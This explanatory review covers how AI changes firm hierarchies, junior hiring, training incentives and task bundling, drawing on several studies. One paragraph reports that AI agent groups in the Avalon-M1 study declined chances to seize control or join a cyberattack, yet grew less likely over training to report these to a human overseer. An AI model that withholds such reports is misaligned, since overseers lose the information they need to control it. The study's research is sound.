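A firm can build a simple hierarchy of machines by sending every request to a cheap model and passing only the failures to a costly one. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per request and the costly one 10 cents. If the cheap model succeeds 70 percent of the time, the average cost is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents per request, which is 6 cents less than using the costly model alone. This saves money as long as the cheap model solves more than 10 percent of requests.

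But the firm also has to check whether the cheap model succeeded. If checking costs 3 cents per request, the saving falls to 3 cents, and the cheap model must solve more than 40 percent of requests for the firm to save anything. If the firm can recognise hard requests in advance, it can send them straight to the costly model, much as workers who can screen problems send hard ones straight to a specialist.

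Here, as in the theory, common problems stay at the bottom and scarce resources go to the rarer ones, but the layers serve a different purpose. Garicano's firm uses layers to save on learning. Copying a trained model's knowledge costs almost nothing, so these layers save on the cost of running large models.

Layers can also appear when every agent is the same model. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents, where a "CEO" agent could hire up to eight specialists and give them roles. The agents communicated through a message board and shared files. They all received the same reward for the group's result and worked under time pressure.

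During training, the CEO agent increasingly created a middle layer without being told to. In software-building tasks, "lead engineers" rose from about 1 percent of hires to 11 percent. Specialists read the lead's work record 15 times as often as another specialist's. The CEO agent looked at the lead's record 25 times as often as at other specialists' and gave the others much less attention than in teams without a lead. The lead's role resembles that of the foreman who keeps simple questions from reaching the engineer.

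The lead's own work doesn't fit the theory, in which a solver spends all her time helping. The lead did about twice as much production work as the other specialists, and only 6.5 percent of its actions were coordination, compared with 31 percent of theirs. Zarov and colleagues compare the group to a surgical team, in which one member does the central work and the others support it.

The lead also didn't start with more knowledge, since every agent was a copy of the same model. It differed only in its instructions and in what it had read and done during the task. Reading takes time, so it still helps somewhat to have one agent keep track of the whole program while others consult it. But the other agents mainly needed to know the state of the program, not the answer to a rare problem. Theories in which managers handle information or coordinate work explain this better than the knowledge account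 does.

Checking grew along with hierarchy. The share of groups in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40 to 67 percent, and verifiers rose from 8 to 19 percent of hires. This fits Xu and colleagues' view that fallible AI creates a need for checking, although here the checkers had no more expertise than the agents they checked.

*Organizational principles enable collective intelligence in embodied AI* (Ji, Hyun and Chen, 2026) describes teams of up to 50 AI agents that fought simulated wildfires with firefighters, bulldozers, drones and helicopters. The layers of management depended on the order of the work. Some managers divided up tasks that agents could do at the same time, such as searching different areas, while others controlled steps that had to happen in order, such as finding a fire before sending in a crew. Teams that people designed this way scored 64 percent higher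 on average than four other set-ups, and teams that language models designed scored 44 percent higher. Managers helped even though their knowledge was no rarer than that of the agents below them, which also favours the coordination account.

### Do machines avoid the cost of asking?

*Organizing Intelligence* gives reasons why groups of AI agents might need less hierarchy than people do. Copies of one model represent knowledge in the same way, can share a single goal, and can pass on all their notes and unfinished work, whereas a person has to summarise. If so, the helping cost could be very low.

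Coordination took up 12 percent of working time in Avalon-M1 groups with one specialist and 30 percent in those with eight. That is less than it would have been if every agent had communicated with every other, and close to what one would expect if messages passed through a hierarchy. Groups that spent very little or very much of their time coordinating did worse than average.

The groups' main benefit was speed. Groups with eight specialists scored 39 percent on a test of difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 24 percent for one agent. But across a wider range of tests, a single agent that could produce as much text as the whole group achieved about four-fifths of the gain. The groups reached similar scores in about a third of the time. They didn't improve results on the coding tests, even though lead engineers had become more common in software.

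A firm that uses such groups also needs them to tell people when something is wrong. In two tests, the agents had a chance to take control from people or join a cyberattack. They refused, but as training went on they became less likely to report it to a human overseer. In a third test, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents reported less because training never rewarded reporting, though they didn't test this.

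## Is AI removing junior jobs and management layers, and who then becomes an expert?

In the models of the last two sections, AI's effect on hiring depends on what the AI can do and where firms use it. In the table, juniors are people who know little and seniors are people who know a lot.

| Kind of AI | Junior hiring | Senior hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, can work alone | Falls, because agents do routine work | Rises, because agents need supervision |
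| Advanced, can work alone | Holds up, because AI can answer juniors' questions | Falls, except for the most knowledgeable |
| Can only advise | Holds up | Falls if the AI is advanced |
| Makes mistakes, replaces workers | Falls, and firms want juniors who know more | Falls a little less at first |
| Makes mistakes, helps workers or solvers | Firms accept juniors who know less | Rises or falls, depending on the use |

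The main versions of these models have only two layers, so they can't predict how many layers a firm will keep. In the older theory, AI should remove layers if it makes answers easier to find, as easier learning does, and add layers if it makes human experts easier to consult.

Ide and Talamàs suggest that how autonomous the AI is explains why studies disagree about who benefits. If so, junior jobs should shrink where AI does the work and remain steady where it only helps workers.

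### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

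Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young people in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the gap was 15 percent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

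Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. Young people became less likely to leave highly exposed jobs, and this drop was at least as large as in jobs with little exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic to see whether the kind of AI use matters. Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude by whether the AI does a task for the user (automation) or helps the user with it. Where automation was one standard deviation more common, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The difference was smaller for older workers. Helping had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with about 2 points more growth among workers aged 41 to 49. This fits the idea that autonomy matters, but the data describe how people use one company's model, not what their employers have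 installed.

The results on pay fit the theory less well. In Ide and Talamàs's model, basic autonomous AI lowers the pay of the least knowledgeable people, but they stay employed. In the payroll data, base pay hardly differs between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, and the number of young workers changes instead. Employers may be slow to cut starting salaries, in which case a pay gap should open later. The data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

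### Could something else explain the gap?

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need degrees, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this gap to 9 points.

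It's unclear which figure is better. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for college removes part of AI's own effect. Among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed lost young workers while the least exposed gained them, so worse schooling can't fully explain the decline. But among occupations where most people have degrees, exposure made little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the AI explanation.

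The pandemic also distorted hiring. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss reversed the earlier gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later, when the return to normal should have been over.

Interest rates also rose in 2022, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the estimate at 18 points. Adjusting for remote work lowers it to 15. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounts for much more of the relationship. Leaving out computer occupations changes little.

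The ADP sample may overstate the national gap because it contains few very small firms and too many exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 points in a large government survey, where it may have been zero. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the 19 percent figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

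### Firms that adopted AI, and other countries

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't rules out some of these explanations, because interest rates and the pandemic affected both groups. Hosseini and Lichtinger made this comparison in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using American résumés and job adverts. As Xu and colleagues report, junior employment at adopting firms fell by 9 to 10 percent relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment barely changed. Adopters hired fewer juniors and, as Garicano notes in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), promoted more of the ones they already had.

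But firms choose whether to adopt AI. A firm that already plans to manage with fewer juniors has a good reason to buy it, and would then show the same pattern even if the AI had no effect on junior jobs.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In the United Kingdom, Klein Teeselink (2025) found signs that AI was displacing junior workers, as in the American studies. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that many people used chatbots and that their tasks had changed, but saw little effect on earnings. In Brazil, de Souza found that AI seemed to displace young people in administrative jobs and help those in production jobs.

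American firms are probably hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI. AI is a plausible cause of part of the fall, but how large a part is much less clear.

### Are companies removing layers?

None of these studies records who reports to whom. If anything, Hosseini and Lichtinger's result implies that managers have fewer subordinates each. A firm with four juniors for each senior that loses 9 percent of its juniors and keeps its seniors ends up with about 3.6 juniors per senior. Xu and colleagues' model predicts this for the early stages of replacing workers with AI, and it is the opposite of what most people mean by a flatter firm. But the evidence is indirect, because a senior employee isn't necessarily a manager.

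Claims that AI is flattening firms come largely from announcements. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced a restructuring of the payments company Block in a post quoted by Libgober. He wrote that AI tools, "paired with smaller and flatter teams", were changing how to run a company. The quoted passage does not state how many layers Block had before or after, and an executive may prefer to credit AI for cuts that have other causes. *Organizing Intelligence* says today's labour market has flatter organisation charts and steady or rising demand for experienced managers, but gives no measurements of either.

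Researchers have better measurements for the AI that firms used before ChatGPT. In a 2023 working paper, Babina and colleagues used résumés and job adverts to show that as American firms invested in AI, their share of junior employees rose and their shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. These firms became flatter, but the change in junior jobs was the opposite of what Hosseini and Lichtinger found. The contrast fits the distinction between advising and doing the work, because earlier AI mostly made predictions for people to act on. It could also reflect the kinds of firm that invested early. Large American firms were already removing management layers in the 1980s and 1990s, partly because of foreign competition, so AI isn't necessarily the reason a firm is flatter in 2026.

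Theory gives no general reason to expect flattening either. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows that AI reduces the number of layers if a firm that has AI, and more layers than it needed before AI, can always drop one without raising its costs. Assuming this condition is close to assuming the result. In Libgober's model, AI that lets headquarters attend to more leads to smaller teams, while AI that simplifies the whole organisation's environment leads to larger ones.

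### How juniors pay for their training

In the basic theory, people acquire knowledge at a fixed cost and learn nothing from being given an answer. But in many professions, people learn by doing routine work beside someone who knows more and asking questions as they go. AI could therefore reduce the number of people who can solve hard problems in the future, both by doing the routine work and by answering the questions.

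Firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a competitor can hire the trainee afterwards, a problem Gary Becker analysed. Juniors overcome this reluctance by doing work that covers the cost of their training. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI can review the contracts, the associate can no longer cover the cost of her training this way.

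AI can also make fully trained people more productive, which makes training more valuable. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the first is more than e (about 2.72) times the second, training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where this number comes from. A trainee works unpaid and can leave at any time, taking what she has learned with her. If the firm taught her everything in the first month, she would leave in the second. It must therefore teach slowly enough that finishing always pays better than leaving. If a fully trained person produces C a year, and people discount the future at a rate r, then a trainee with τ years to go can produce at most

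C · e^(−rτ)

Over T years of training, the firm collects work worth T · C · e^(−rT) in today's money, where C is an expert's yearly output and r is the interest rate. Longer training gives the firm more years of unpaid work, but the trainee has to start at a lower level. The firm gains most when training lasts 1/r years, which is ten years if r is 10 percent. The trainee then starts at C/e, or 37 percent of an expert's output.

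Suppose AI can do the work of anyone who produces less than M, and costs nothing. If M is below C/e, the training doesn't change, because the trainee already starts above the AI's level. If M is higher, the firm must bring her up to M at the start and has less left to teach in return for her work. Training then lasts only ln(C/M)/r years. The table measures output and the firm's gain in years of an expert's pre-AI output.

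| Case | Expert's output (C) | AI's level (M) | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | – | – | 10 | 3.7 |
| AI does basic work | 1 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| AI does more | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| AI also helps experts | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| AI helps experts more | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.75 | 10 | 8.1 |

The gain doesn't account for the time partners spend teaching. If that time is worth 2.5, the firm in the third row stops training people. In the fourth row, the firm gains more than before AI, although the ratio is well below e (about 2.72). A ratio above e guarantees that training remains worthwhile, but training can also continue at a lower ratio.

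The result doesn't show which professions are above the threshold. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo suggests that a company could compare what its experts produce using AI with what the AI produces alone. The article also discusses two costly remedies, in which trainees agree to work for less after training or governments offer grants and loans. Rayo prefers that universities teach general principles well enough for graduates to start above the AI's level.

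### Who trains whom

Garicano and Rayo consider whether a firm will train anyone. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, considers what happens to the economy when each generation of experts trains the next. The 2025 version includes a rough calculation of how much automating entry-level work could slow growth. In percentage points a year, the loss is

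100(1 + g) · [1 − (1 − a · k^(1/θ))^(θ/L)]

where

- g is the growth rate before AI, set at 2 percent
- a is the share of entry-level tasks that AI takes over
- k is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, set at 65 percent
- θ measures how much experts differ in skill, set at 0.5
- L is the number of years people spend as novices and then as experts, set at 20 each

Annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points if AI takes over 5 percent of entry-level tasks, and by about 0.35 points if it takes over 30 percent. In the 30 percent case, output is about 7 percent higher after a decade but nearly 20 percent lower after a century. The slower growth would cancel the initial gain in about twenty years.

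Ide presents this as an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out any new junior jobs or inventions that AI might bring, and it depends heavily on k. If passing on tacit knowledge accounted for half of growth instead of 65 percent, the larger loss would be 0.20 points.

A 2026 revision shows that growth can slow even if every junior still finds a job. In this version, a junior acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for. When the best experts automate some of their juniors' tasks, they take on fewer juniors, and the rest work for weaker experts. Those juniors learn less and pass on less when they later teach.

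In the revision's numerical example, each expert needs 1.7 juniors before the change and 1.2 after it. The model's formulas imply that output rises by 68 percent at once, but growth per generation falls from about 30 percent to 10 percent. Three generations later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the change, and the gap keeps widening.

In this model, the best experts automate too much because juniors can't pay them enough to stop. Many juniors would pay for a place, but they have no money, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. Ide cites acceptance rates of 1 percent or less at McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group. These low rates fit the model, though firms also reject people they consider unsuitable.

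The span of control therefore determines how many people learn from each expert, as well as how many she can help. The theory of knowledge hierarchies omits the effect on learning. If AI narrows spans at first, as Xu and colleagues predict, it could also slow the spread of expertise. But if AI saves experts a lot of supervision time, they may take on more projects and more juniors in total, and knowledge would spread faster. Ide finds that this happens only if machines are much more productive than juniors and the juniors' tasks don't hold up the expert's other work.

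Some evidence suggests that the choice of mentor matters. Emanuel and colleagues found that young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. The evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors is still anecdotal and includes reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The employment studies above don't track the people firms decided not to hire.

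### Will there be enough experts anyway?

Many firms have more juniors than they need to replace their seniors. If a law firm has four associates for each partner, and associates stay eight years while partners stay twenty, ten associates finish their training for every partnership that falls vacant. If the firm hires a fifth fewer associates, it still has eight candidates for each vacancy. The economy has a smaller surplus than the firm, because associates who don't become partners often become experts somewhere else.

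Some routine work also teaches very little. In one extension of Ide's model, automating tasks that involve no real contact with an expert raises output without harming training. A technology that creates new work for juniors speeds up growth.

AI might also teach beginners. It can show them many examples and answer questions at any hour, without taking up a solver's time. The customer-support agents in an earlier section kept some of their extra speed when their AI assistant broke down, which suggests that they had learned from it. When Ide adds AI advisers to the 2025 model, they help people who failed to learn enough early in their careers, but they also give beginners less reason to learn, because an adviser can make up for the missing knowledge.

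The shortage would matter less if AI made human expertise unnecessary. Ide doubts this will happen soon, because somebody has to judge when the AI's work is reliable. That argument is weaker in mathematics and some programming, where a computer can check much of the work.

### Jobs that are hard to split

Exposure measures count the tasks AI can do, but employers hire people for whole jobs. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that AI's effect on a job also depends on the cost of separating its tasks. In a weak bundle, a firm can give one task to AI and leave the rest to people. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the person who does the whole job. Coy explains this in *May Your Job Be Messy* as Ronald Coase's question about firms, applied to a single job.

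A call centre can send password resets to an AI agent and keep its staff for other calls, because one caller's problem has little to do with the next. A radiologist's job is harder to divide because, as Garicano noted in a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, but they are now among the best-paid medical specialists, and hospitals are hiring record numbers of them. Garicano suggested that tasks stay in one job when people must coordinate them closely, when doing one task teaches something useful for another, or when an employer can judge only the combined result.

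Marginal Revolution's *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026) also gives Garicano's example of a head of engineering, who decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and then has to win over workers and senior managers. Much of the job depends on knowing that particular plant. That knowledge helps protect the job from AI, but the protection could weaken as firms give AI agents access to more of their records and conversations.

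The argument offers another explanation for why seniors have done better than juniors. Firms often give beginners separate, well-defined tasks because these are easy to explain and check, which also makes them easy to hand to AI. Seniors could then keep their jobs even if the AI knew as much as they do. But the strength of a bundle is hard to measure in advance, and it is easier to call radiology a strong bundle now that radiologists have kept their jobs.

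*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows that a strong bundle can also preserve the most expert job while eliminating the less expert one that used to handle the automated task. For example, an engineering department could keep its head of engineering but lose the junior job in which she learned how the plant works.
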